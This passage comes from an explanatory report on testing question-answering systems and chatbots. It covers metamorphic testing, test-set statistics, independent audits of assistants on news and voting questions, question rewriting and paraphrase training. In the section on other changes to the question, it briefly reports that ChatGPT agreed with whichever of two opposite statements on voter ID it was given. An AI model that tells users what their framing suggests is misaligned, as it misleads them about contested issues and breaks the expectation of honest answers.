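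A language model can be used to filter out invalid questions. Liu and colleagues choose an answer from a passage and have a language model write a question for it. The same model then answers the question five times, and they keep the question only if the most common reply matches the chosen answer. This raised the share of valid questions from 82% to 97% for questions about a single word or phrase, and from 33% to 96% for questions about how two things are related. But the filter also discards good questions that the model can't answer, and those may be the most useful ones for testing a strong system.

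False alarms also occur when two different answers are both right. Asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model might answer "son" one time and "successor" the next. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software treated "unknown" and a similar reply with the same meaning as different answers.

These errors matter more as a system improves, because they make up a larger share of the failures a developer has to inspect. Suppose 10% of tests reveal real faults and another 5% are false alarms, so two-thirds of the failures are real. If a better model reduces the real faults to 2% but the false alarms stay at 5%, only 29% of the failures are real.

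A test can also pass when both answers are wrong, as with a chatbot that always names the previous prime minister. QAAskeR might not catch the error either, because the chatbot could answer yes when asked whether that person is prime minister. Metamorphic testing reduces the number of correct answers a tester needs, but some are still necessary.

### How to build a test set

A developer can start with a random sample of real questions, perhaps 500, from the system's records. The sample should include the unanswered and repeated questions that Doran and Dahl recommend looking for. Someone should then check the original answers to at least some of the questions, to find errors that stay the same when the wording changes.

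Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations suited to the system. It also helps to include one that leaves the question unchanged, to measure how often answers differ by chance, and one that should change the answer, such as adding "not".

Two people should check a sample of the altered questions before the system answers them, so that the answers can't influence their judgement. They need to decide whether a user might plausibly ask each question and whether the right answer is still the same. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how well two people agree. It corrects for agreement by chance:

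kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each approve 90% of the questions, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, so they should discuss the disagreements and clarify their rules. Liu and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.75 when checking faults.

After running the tests, the developer should inspect a random sample of the failures for each relation. If relation *r* produced *F*(*r*) failures and a share *v*(*r*) of the inspected ones were real, the share of real faults in the whole run is roughly:

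share of real faults = sum over *r* of [*F*(*r*) × *v*(*r*)] / sum over *r* of *F*(*r*)

This gives each relation the right weight, which a plain average of the shares doesn't.

Every percentage also needs a margin of error. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 12% of 500 questions fail, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 9% and 15%. If the developer inspects 100 randomly chosen failures and 62% are real, the margin is 9.5 percentage points. The formula is unreliable for very small samples, such as the 20 Google questions, so statisticians use other methods for them.

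Ten versions of one question provide less information than ten separate questions. Counting 500 questions in ten versions each as 5,000 independent tests makes the margin of error appear to be only 0.9 points. But the versions of a question often fail together, so the real margin could be almost as wide as it is for 500 questions. Adding new questions usually narrows the margin more than adding more versions of old ones.

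A developer can use the same test set to check whether an update has made the system worse. If the new version fails 20 questions that the old one passed and passes 8 that the old one failed, the net loss is 12 questions, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(20 + 8), or 10. The update has probably done some harm, but the developer would need to test more questions to tell how much.

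## Independent tests of assistants in public use

Outsiders can test a public assistant only by asking it questions and marking the answers. In 2025 and 2026, broadcasters, research groups and journalists did this with thousands of questions about news, voting and general knowledge. Their headline failure rates ranged from 0% to 90% of answers, largely because they chose different questions and counted different things as failures. Most asked each question once, in one wording, so they measured accuracy rather than robustness.

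### How the choice of questions changes the score

An older comparison shows that results depend heavily on what the question writers know. In *Schema2QA*, Xu, Campagna and colleagues (2020) tested Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on questions about restaurants, alongside their own Stanford University system, which turns questions into database queries.

For the first test, paid online workers saw a list of the properties in the database, such as a restaurant's rating, and wrote questions that used them. For the second, workers asked anything they liked about restaurants without seeing the list. The researchers then removed the questions that the database couldn't answer, which left 169 of 300. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Some figures are calculated from the differences that Xu and colleagues report.

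| System | Writers saw the list | Writers didn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Schema2QA | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Siri | 51.3% | about 67% |
| Google Assistant | 42.2% | about 60% |
| Alexa | 40.6% | about 45% |

All three commercial assistants did better on the second test, even though 31% of its questions used three or more properties, compared with 15% in the first. Siri overtook the Stanford system. Xu and colleagues explain that the companies had tuned their assistants to popular requests, so the assistants could be right without fully understanding the question. For example, the assistants listed nearby restaurants by default, which is what many people want. The Stanford system did worse because the writers used a wider vocabulary when they had no list to follow. Its marking was also stricter, because its database query had to be exactly right, while the assistants only had to give a correct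 answer.

These scores are now history, but the choice of questions matters just as much in newer tests, as two studies of voting information show.

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the US democracy group States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on standard questions, such as when a state holds its general election. In autumn 2025, researchers found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they found none in 402 responses.

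The products were still imperfect. Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions partway through the second round, and at least 79 of the 402 responses were bare lists of links, which contain no statement that could be wrong. The second round also covered fewer states and more kinds of question. Answers without errors could still be incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

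In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found much worse results. They chose ten states partly because the voting rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. When they asked six chatbots ordinary voters' questions in English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. All six chatbots said, in English or Spanish, that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot solely because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled against this in 2025. The ISD team warns that its figures describe these higher-risk states, not the whole country.

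### What counts as a failure

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test of news questions for their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the broadcasters asked them in 14 languages. A group of 271 journalists marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

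The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers. The broadcasters asked 3,113 questions in all, but most of the others were local questions that don't count towards the 45%.

The most common significant problem was poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, and it affected 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 34%.

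Results also varied widely between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" On a comparable measure, 37% of answers in the BBC's part of the new test had a significant problem, down from 51% in an earlier BBC test.

The test conditions differed slightly from ordinary use. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would add. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks, giving the assistants access to more good sources than usual. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and the integrity of information (EBU, 2025).

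The 90% figure comes from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. Forum AI, which develops automated graders, gave 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. Nine in ten answers about US elections failed for accuracy, political bias or choice of sources, such as citing a news outlet controlled by a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% of them failed only because of bias or sources.

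Across all subjects, 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual error, compared with 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. AI models did the marking, although Forum AI calls the answers "expert-judged". Human experts defined the standards, and Forum AI adjusted the marking models until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time.

It's hard to tell from that one figure how accurate the error rates are. If the AI judges had wrongly flagged 14% of accurate answers, even a perfect chatbot would have had a measured error rate of 14%, above ChatGPT's 9%. The judges must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of accurate answers, but they may have missed many errors. To interpret the results, readers need separate rates of false alarms and missed errors for each criterion.

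### Right answers with weak sources

Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* by searching Google for questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions. It ran the test in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had switched the summaries from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports 4,326 searches and a rise in accuracy from 85% to 91%.

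Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported what each summary claimed. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives the results for 158 questions with usable summaries from both rounds:

| Summary | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

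The widely reported rise from 37% to 56% is therefore a rise in the share of all 158 summaries that answered correctly but included an unsupported claim. The Decoder presents these figures as shares of the correct answers only, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%. States United describes the figures as error rates, although every summary included in them answered correctly.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and may concern a detail the user didn't ask about. Oumi compared each summary with the extracts that Google's links pointed to, so the support could have been elsewhere on the same page. AI models judged both the answers and the sources, and people checked only a small sample. With 158 questions, each of the two figures has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 19 points.

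Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for, and said it preferred its own smaller, fact-checked version. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two versions. That addresses the wrong answers but not the choice of questions. People mostly search for easier things, so the 9% error rate on SimpleQA can't be applied to all Google searches. Some news reports made this mistake when they estimated the number of wrong answers per hour.

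### The same questions in English and Spanish

The ISD study comes closer to a test of robustness because ISD asked every question in both English and Spanish. A state's voting rules are the same in either language, so the right answer shouldn't change.

For each of the ten states, the team wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. In June 2026 it put all of them to six chatbots, which produced 2,400 answers. Researchers first used official sources to compile correct answers to the ordinary questions. An AI model then checked the chatbots' answers for possible errors and omissions, and seven analysts made the final judgements.

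The table shows how many answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete in English, and how far that share fell in Spanish.

| Chatbot | English | Drop in Spanish, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | over 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | over 20 |
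| All six | 71% | 16 |

Gemini was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.5 in English, but its score dropped about three times as much in Spanish, so testing only in English would have missed a large difference in robustness. About 64% of the overall drop came from answers that were incomplete or unclear rather than wrong. On the question of whether people in a given state could vote by post, 77% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones.

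De la Fuente and colleagues don't report worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a chatbot answered fully in both languages, but their overall figures put it between 26% and 55%. It can't be higher than 55% because only 55% of the Spanish answers were good. It would be 26% (71% + 55% − 100%) if the failures in the two languages overlapped as little as possible. ISD offers its data to researchers, who could calculate the exact figure.

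According to ISD, de la Fuente has suggested that the gap may exist because there are fewer sources in Spanish. The chatbots' failure to search may also contribute. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The chatbots probably answered these questions from memory, which seems to work especially badly for Spanish speakers.

The chatbots rejected the false claim in leading questions about as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). The ISD team thinks these rates were high because journalists had already debunked many of the claims, and warns that chatbots may do worse with new or local rumours. An AI model graded these answers, and analysts checked 5% of them.

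An earlier test also found a gap between the languages. Fortune (2024) reported that two news organisations, Proof News and Factchequeado, tested popular models before the 2024 US election and found incorrect information in 43% of English answers and more than half of Spanish ones. The two studies used different questions and marking, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

ISD's results may also be out of date for some products. On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now has access to voting information compiled with state and local officials, in multiple languages. Even in June, the scores may not have reflected the answers voters saw, because ISD reached five of the six models through connections meant for software developers, which can lack the instructions and election safeguards that companies add to their apps.

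### Other changes to the question

ISD also tested, by accident, how a question's wording affects the answer. Utah requires postal voters to supply four identifying digits, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. A voter who read one of the other five could wrongly think that a ballot without the digits would not count.

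Forum AI asked chatbots about two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, while Grok took the same side both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. Grok's answers would pass an ordinary consistency test, but they failed this one because Forum AI wanted a balanced answer.

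In a guide published with their news study, the EBU and BBC list oversensitivity to wording as a fault that developers should fix. Asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told the Canadian broadcaster that he had started one mainly against Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian broadcaster that his target was mainly the European Union. The difference may have come from the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources or from the change of assistant. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the study wasn't designed to test this.

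Suzgun, Shen and colleagues deliberately altered their questions in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). Over two weeks in February 2026, they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories in six languages, usually within a day of publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

On one day in April, they also asked the questions without the answer options, which gave them 850 pairs of results. Accuracy was 16% to 17% lower on average without the options, and 11% to 13% lower for the best chatbots. Some of the drop occurred because the chatbots could no longer guess from the options. A chatbot that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest from five options will score 84%. Options can also help a chatbot recognise the right figure among several in an article. People who ask about the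 news don't normally supply options, so the lower scores are a better guide to everyday use.

The researchers then changed a factual detail in some questions, as a reader might after misremembering a story. Chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on questions without false details scored between 19% and 70% on these. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The one that noticed the most false details, 80%, came second for accuracy, behind a chatbot that noticed only 59% but was better at finding the right facts.

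Suzgun and colleagues also found that accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Unlike ISD, they asked different questions in each language, so the Hindi questions may have been harder. The chatbots' searches also seem to have contributed, since the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering in Hindi.

The assistants' rankings differ from test to test. ChatGPT or its underlying model was the most accurate in the Forum AI and ISD tests, while Suzgun and colleagues found GPT-5 less accurate than the main models from Google, Anthropic and xAI. Gemini came last in the broadcasters' test, mainly because of problems with its sources, but second in ISD's English results. Newer versions of the products explain some of these differences, but the tests also used different questions and criteria.

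### What a test of robustness would add

None of these audits systematically tested live products with several ordinary paraphrases of each question. Full Fact's daily benchmark is also meant to cover wording, but its published examples mostly concern answers that changed from day to day. The EBU and BBC suggest that future tests cover more of the ways people might ask about the news.

A tester could start with 100 real questions and prepare five versions of each: the original, an ordinary paraphrase, one with typing mistakes, one transcribed by a speech recogniser, and one placed in the middle of a longer message. All five would have the same right answer. Questions with false premises would belong in a separate set, because a good response has to challenge them.

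The tester would also need to repeat each version. If a chatbot has a probability *p* of answering correctly whatever the wording, the chance that one of two answers is right and the other wrong is:

*P*(one right, one wrong) = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 80%, this happens 32% of the time even though the wording has no effect. Someone who asked each version once could easily mistake this for a lack of robustness. The same problem affects the Utah example, because ISD asked each question only once per chatbot and language.

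Asking five versions of each of 100 questions five times would produce 2,500 answers per assistant, slightly more than ISD collected from all six of its chatbots. That may be why auditors prefer to cover more subjects with one wording. In the broadcasters' study, each journalist marked about 11 answers on average. Auditors could reduce the marking by having software compare the answers to different versions, as in metamorphic testing, and having people mark only the conflicts and a random sample of the rest.

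Auditors could choose difficult subjects for such a test, since they would compare each chatbot with itself. But to estimate how often the public gets a wrong answer, they would need a random sample of real questions, and only the companies have full records of what people ask.

These audits also rarely compare assistants with ordinary search, although NPR and NewsGuard did so in their propaganda test. If a chatbot gives incomplete voting advice 16% of the time, its users might be better or worse informed than voters who read a few search results. A researcher could find out by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or ordinary search, as the Oxford team did with medical questions, and then checking whether they knew how to cast a valid vote.

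## Rewriting a question before it is answered

If an assistant can't answer "how to store honey so it doesn't get weird", its developers can improve the assistant or change the question. In question rewriting, software turns the user's words into something the existing assistant handles better, such as "how to keep honey fresh", and sends that instead.

A company often has several answering systems behind one assistant, each trained on different data. *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (2022), by Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon, explains that replacing every system would require new training examples for each, which is expensive and generally not feasible. The company can instead train a single rewriter to serve all of them, without changing the answering systems.

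*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) describes how Alexa rewrote requests before interpreting them. Software went through the logs each day to learn how users had rephrased their requests, and stored the rewrites in a database. Alexa then looked up each new request in the database. The lookup added hardly any delay, but it couldn't help with requests that weren't stored there.

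### Seven causes of unanswered questions

*Answering Unanswered Questions through Semantic Reformulations in Spoken QA* (Faustini, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes SURF, an Amazon model that can rewrite questions that were not in its training data. To find out what SURF needed to fix, the researchers compared answered and unanswered questions in a sample of 10 million from an unnamed "leading voice assistant". They worked from transcripts and did not study speech recognition errors.

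Longer questions and questions with rarer words were less likely to get an answer. The share of direct questions, which begin with words such as "who" or "how much", was 10.4 percentage points lower among unanswered questions than among answered ones, and the share of yes-or-no questions was 8.5 points higher.

The researchers identified seven causes of failure that rewriting might fix:

| Cause | Question | Rewritten question |
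|---|---|---|
| Slips and faulty grammar | does strawberries no i mean blueberries grow on top of tree | do blueberries grow on trees |
| Everyday words that sources don't use | how to store honey so it doesn't get weird | how to keep honey fresh |
| Complicated structure | my hamburger patty is in the fridge for four days should i throw it | how long can hamburger patty be refrigerated |
| Yes-or-no form | Do box turtles live in Japan? | Where do box turtles live? |
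| False premise | was winston churchill's mother an american nurse | who was winston churchill's mother |
| Too much detail | what is the maximum salary of a plumber in san francisco | what is the income of a plumber in california |
| Irrelevant information | our pet dog was playing in the park and ate a rat is that safe | what happens if a dog eats a rat |

Faustini and colleagues don't reveal how common each cause was, for confidentiality. Several of the causes reflect the technology of the time. Yes-or-no questions, for example, were hard because the system had to find a passage and then work out whether it implied yes or no. Current language models should be able to interpret most of the questions in the table without a rewrite.

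### How SURF rewrites questions

SURF has three operations. Repair removes slips, corrects grammar and replaces informal words. Reshaping makes a question direct. For example, it turns "Do any universities in Germany offer degree programs taught in English?" into "Which universities in Germany offer degree programs in English?", and a list of universities answers both. Generalisation removes details or replaces them with broader ones, in the hope that a related answer is better than none. Reshaping and generalisation always include repair.

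One model performs all three operations. The researchers built it from BART, a fairly small language model, and put a label in front of each question to specify the operation. They trained it in two stages.

The first stage used 1.2 million pairs from a public collection of badly worded questions and better versions. Simple rules sorted the questions by type. A pair became an example of repair if both versions were of the same type, and an example of reshaping if only the second was a direct question. This took little effort, but in some pairs the second version changed the meaning. One pair matched "do blackholes exist?" with "why do black holes exist?", and another matched a question about the 2000 Olympics with one about the 2008 Olympics.

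For the second stage, the researchers used hand-written rewrites of 3,851 questions, which also covered generalisation. The instructions barred annotators from changing the user's intent, for example by turning a question about whether thawed chicken can be refrozen into one about how long frozen chicken keeps. The first stage still helped, raising the share of previously unanswered questions that reshaping got answered from 9.3% to 13.2%.

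### Answered and answered well

The researchers tested SURF on one million questions that the assistant had failed to answer. In a separate check, people judged whether the new answers met the need behind the original question.

| Operation | Questions that got an answer | Exact answers | Partly relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9.4% | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| Reshaping | 13.2% | 46% | 18% | 36% |
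| Generalisation | 14.3% | 49% | 22% | 29% |
| Reshaping, then generalisation | 17.9% | 48% | 25% | 26% |
| Best operation for each question | 24.2% | – | – | – |

The last three columns are shares of the answers that people judged, not of all the questions. Faustini and colleagues report that up to 24% of unanswered questions got answers and that 75% of the answers were relevant. The 75% includes partly relevant answers. The 24% is an upper limit because reaching it requires trying every rewrite of every question, which was too slow for a live assistant.

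Reshaping followed by generalisation produced exact answers to about 8.6% of the million questions (48% of 17.9%) and irrelevant answers to about 4.6%. Whether that is an improvement depends on *c*, the harm of an irrelevant answer relative to the benefit of an exact one. If partly relevant answers score zero, the total per 100 questions is 8.6 − 4.6*c*, so rewriting is better than not answering only if *c* is below about 1.9. For reshaping alone, the limit is about 1.3. These estimates are rough because the judges saw equal numbers of each question type rather than the mix users ask.

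Amazon's researchers deployed only the reshaping operation, because adding generalisation doubled the delay. The assistant rewrote only questions it had failed to answer, so rewriting couldn't spoil a correct answer. Faustini and colleagues report that the assistant answered millions of these requests, and that feedback from a sample of users matched or exceeded the judges' ratings. They give no figures for the live system. Users' feedback may also be too favourable, because people can't always tell that an answer is wrong.

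### When rewriting changes the question

SURF can generalise "Do poisonous pythons live in Miami?" to "Do snakes live in Florida?" The answer to the second is yes, but pythons aren't venomous, so a user who hears only "yes" is misled about both the snakes and the place.

A rewrite that drops a single detail can change the answer. One of SURF's rewrites turned "how long can fleas live without host" into "how long can fleas live". Someone who has just moved into a flat where a cat used to live needs the answer to the first question, which may be very different from the answer to the second.

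Rewriting a question can also add or remove an assumption. A rewrite that asks who Churchill's mother was removes the false claim that she was a nurse. But SURF also changed a question about whether Steven Spielberg went to film school into "where did steven spielberg go to film school", which assumes that he did. It turned "is aspartame safe?" into a question about the health risks of aspartame, which would probably retrieve more alarming pages. A rewriter can therefore create the kind of false premise that language models often accept.

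In the researchers' own check, between 73% and 83% of rewrites kept the user's intent and carried out the operation correctly. An assistant can limit the harm from faulty rewrites by including the changed question in its reply, for example "I couldn't find anything about pythons in Miami, but snakes do live in Florida."

### Follow-up questions in conversation

After hearing that Friedrich Miescher discovered DNA, a user might ask "When?" A rewriter can turn this into "When was DNA discovered?", which makes sense without the conversation.

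In *Can Question Rewriting Help Conversational Question Answering?*, Ishii, Xu and colleagues (2022) found no clear benefit from rewriting questions. Their answering model received a passage containing the answer. On one collection of conversations, it scored an F1 of 84.5 with the original questions and 82.8 to 82.9 with ordinary rewrites. Training the rewriter with rewards for better answers raised the score to between 84.4 and 84.7, mostly because the rewriter learned to leave questions alone. After training, it copied 89.6% of them unchanged.

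The answering model was also very sensitive to wording. Changing "everybody" to "everyone" in "What was everybody doing?" lowered the answer's score from 0.91 to 0, so even a correct rewrite could make the answer worse.

Chen and Zhao's team at Amazon got a better result in the same year. Rewriting raised their system's F1 score from 48.95 to 54.61, about the same as with human rewrites (54.53). The main difference is that their answering model had no access to the earlier conversation, so rewriting supplied information that Ishii's model already had.

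An earlier study, *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* (Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues, 2020), helps explain why results vary. It looked at incomplete follow-up questions that its systems could answer once a person had rewritten them. When the systems were given the right passage, they answered 77% of these questions correctly without any rewriting. A model that receives "When?" and a short passage about DNA can often pick out the date. When the systems had to search for a passage, they answered only 21% correctly, because a search for "When?" has almost nothing to match.

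More recent work also finds that rewriting can help a search. *MTRAG* (2025), a test set of conversations, found rewriting necessary and effective for follow-up questions that don't make sense alone. Its instructions tell the model to stay close to the user's words and to leave complete questions unchanged. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that joined the user's last message to a rewrite by GPT-5.2 and searched with both, which worked better than using either alone. If the rewrite is wrong, the search may still find the right text from the original words.

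Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, found that rewriting lowered answer scores on all eight collections they tested, by an average of 6 points. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model. The search results were almost exactly as good with rewriting as without it, so most of the loss probably occurred when the model wrote its answers. HyDE, which searches with a made-up answer instead of the question, raised answer scores on six of the eight collections. A made-up answer can have the wrong facts and still contain the words a useful page would use.

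Leaving follow-up questions as they are also has drawbacks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations in which users revealed a question one clue at a time. Answers scored 11.7% lower on average than when the model received the whole question at once, even when each search used everything the user had written so far. They scored 16.3% lower when each search used only the latest message.

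### Language models that rewrite searches

Many people use a rewriter without knowing it. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more search queries, and may send more specific ones after reviewing the first results. It can also add the user's location and saved memories. If ChatGPT has stored that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". This is convenient when the user wants vegan food, but it can give unsuitable results when they are choosing a restaurant for friends who eat meat.

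In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) tested how such rewriting affects vector retrieval at Adobe. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote questions in three subjects, with instructions to make them clearer and keep their intent. A standard score for how highly the search ranked the relevant documents fell by 9.0% for finance, rose by 5.1% for COVID-19 and hardly changed for scientific claims. The COVID-19 gain is uncertain because there were only 50 questions on that subject.

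The effect of rewriting depended on whether the new words matched those in the documents. Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" helped because most of the documents used the newer name. Changing "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" to "rollover stock" pushed the relevant document out of the top ten because that document used only "transfer". In another case, the model added "in e-commerce platforms" to a question about personal finance. When the model was instructed to preserve technical terms, rewriting worsened results for 23.6% of finance questions, down from 35.3%.

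Rewriting is also more likely to do harm if the search already works well. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports that it consistently hurt the best retriever and helped weaker ones. Let *A* be a system's accuracy without rewriting, *g* the share of its wrong answers that rewriting corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that rewriting spoils. Then:

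change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *g* − *A* × *h*

If rewriting questions corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, accuracy rises by 8.5 percentage points for a system that was right half the time, but falls by 0.7 points for one that was right 90% of the time.

Searching with several versions of a question can find more, but it also brings in more mistakes. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) found that extra rewrites helped at first, then moved the search away from what the user wanted. Checking every result against the original question limited this drift. Assistants that plan a series of searches can also drift. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, the searches that a model wrote began to move away from the question at the third step and then missed the evidence.

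### The cost of rewriting

Shanian, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Better Together*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of rewriting questions at ServiceNow, a business software company. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite questions for a strong search system. On a collection of about 512,000 simulated company documents, searching with the original questions placed a relevant document in the top ten results 39.2% of the time. The best single method, which restated the question in different words, raised this to 42.9%. Merging the results of four methods, including a search with the original question, raised it to 51.7%.

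Most of that gain came from the variety of the searches. A deeper search with only the original question reached about 44%. But on a collection of ambiguous questions, merging the same four methods did worse than using the best method alone, because the methods found mostly the same documents and the irrelevant documents they shared displaced useful ones.

One of the methods also searches for related questions. If a user asks about the side effects of Tylenol, it might also search for those of ibuprofen. This could find a useful page that covers both, or give the answering model facts about the wrong drug.

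On two collections of general questions, each method that used GPT-4.1 took 9 to 18 times as long as a search with the original question. On the company documents, the search itself took so long that rewriting made little difference to the total time.

Shanian and colleagues therefore simulated a system that ran a second, expanded search only when the first search's best result had a low score. The system ran the second search for 39% of the questions about company documents and kept about half of the gain from expanding every search. Across 1,410 trials, it made the search results worse only once. Kotte was less successful at predicting which questions to rewrite. His selective method did no better overall than never rewriting, and even choosing perfectly whether to rewrite each question would have raised the search score by only about three points.

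The delay matters most in spoken conversation. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) reports that a trained rewriter typically takes 4.2 seconds per question and finishes 95% of questions within 8.3 seconds. That model rewrites problems before another model reasons about them, and the clearer wording shortened the reasoning enough to save time overall. Rewriting a simple question would not save time this way. If a smart speaker needed four seconds for each rewrite and rewrote 39% of questions, the average delay would be 1.6 seconds, but people whose questions were rewritten would wait four seconds.

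## Training models to answer reworded questions alike

Rewriting questions can delay each answer. Developers can instead train the answering model to handle different wordings, which takes more work at the start but usually adds no delay when the model is in use.

### Adding reworded questions to the training data

The simplest method is to train the model on several versions of each question, all with the same right answer. The versions can include errors as well as paraphrases. In the *NoiseQA* tests described earlier, adding simulated speech errors to the training questions recovered half the points that BERT had lost on spoken questions.

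Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, used paraphrases to train question answering models to answer reworded questions alike. They trained a second model to rewrite a question using a suggested word or phrase, so that "incompatible" might become "inconsistent". They used this second model to make 1,062 test questions that annotators agreed meant the same as the originals.

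They also wrote 56 harder questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. According to one passage, *Doctor Who* has been on television since 1963, and filming in HDTV began with a 2009 special. A model correctly answered "2009" when asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" but answered "1963" when asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

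The researchers then retrained three models with 25,000 extra machine-made paraphrases, using a different set of paraphrases for each test. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model and test | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary rewordings | 90.8 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| DrQA, ordinary rewordings | 76.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| BiDAF, ordinary rewordings | 76.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
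| BERT, misleading rewordings | 89.3 | 63.2 | 73.9 |
| DrQA, misleading rewordings | 81.0 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| BiDAF, misleading rewordings | 81.6 | 38.3 | 47.5 |

After retraining, BERT regained about a third of the points it had lost on the ordinary rewordings and two-fifths of those it had lost on the misleading ones. Retraining lowered scores on unaltered questions by at most 1.3 points.

The models in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) are now outdated, but the method is still hard to improve on. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 collections of questions and other language tasks, then tested them on 11 collections of kinds that the training had not covered. Each item came in several wordings. One item asks why someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked, with wordings ranging from "What's the best option?" to "Select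 the most plausible cause".

Training on many wordings helped the two smallest models most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest Llama's score on its worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363, and the smallest Qwen's rose from 0.308 to 0.449.

These gains came from using one wording per training batch, which avoided conflicting updates. A model updates its parameters after each batch of examples. When a batch contained every wording of the same item, the wordings pushed 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions.

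Even so, the gap between a model's best and worst wordings remained 40% to 57% of its performance with every method. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, training on many shuffled wordings lowered the score on its worst wording from 0.519 to 0.458.

### Adding a penalty for disagreement

Training on paraphrases rewards right answers to each version separately. A developer can also penalise the model directly for treating two versions differently:

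loss = error on *q* + error on *q*′ + λ × KL(*p*, *p*′)

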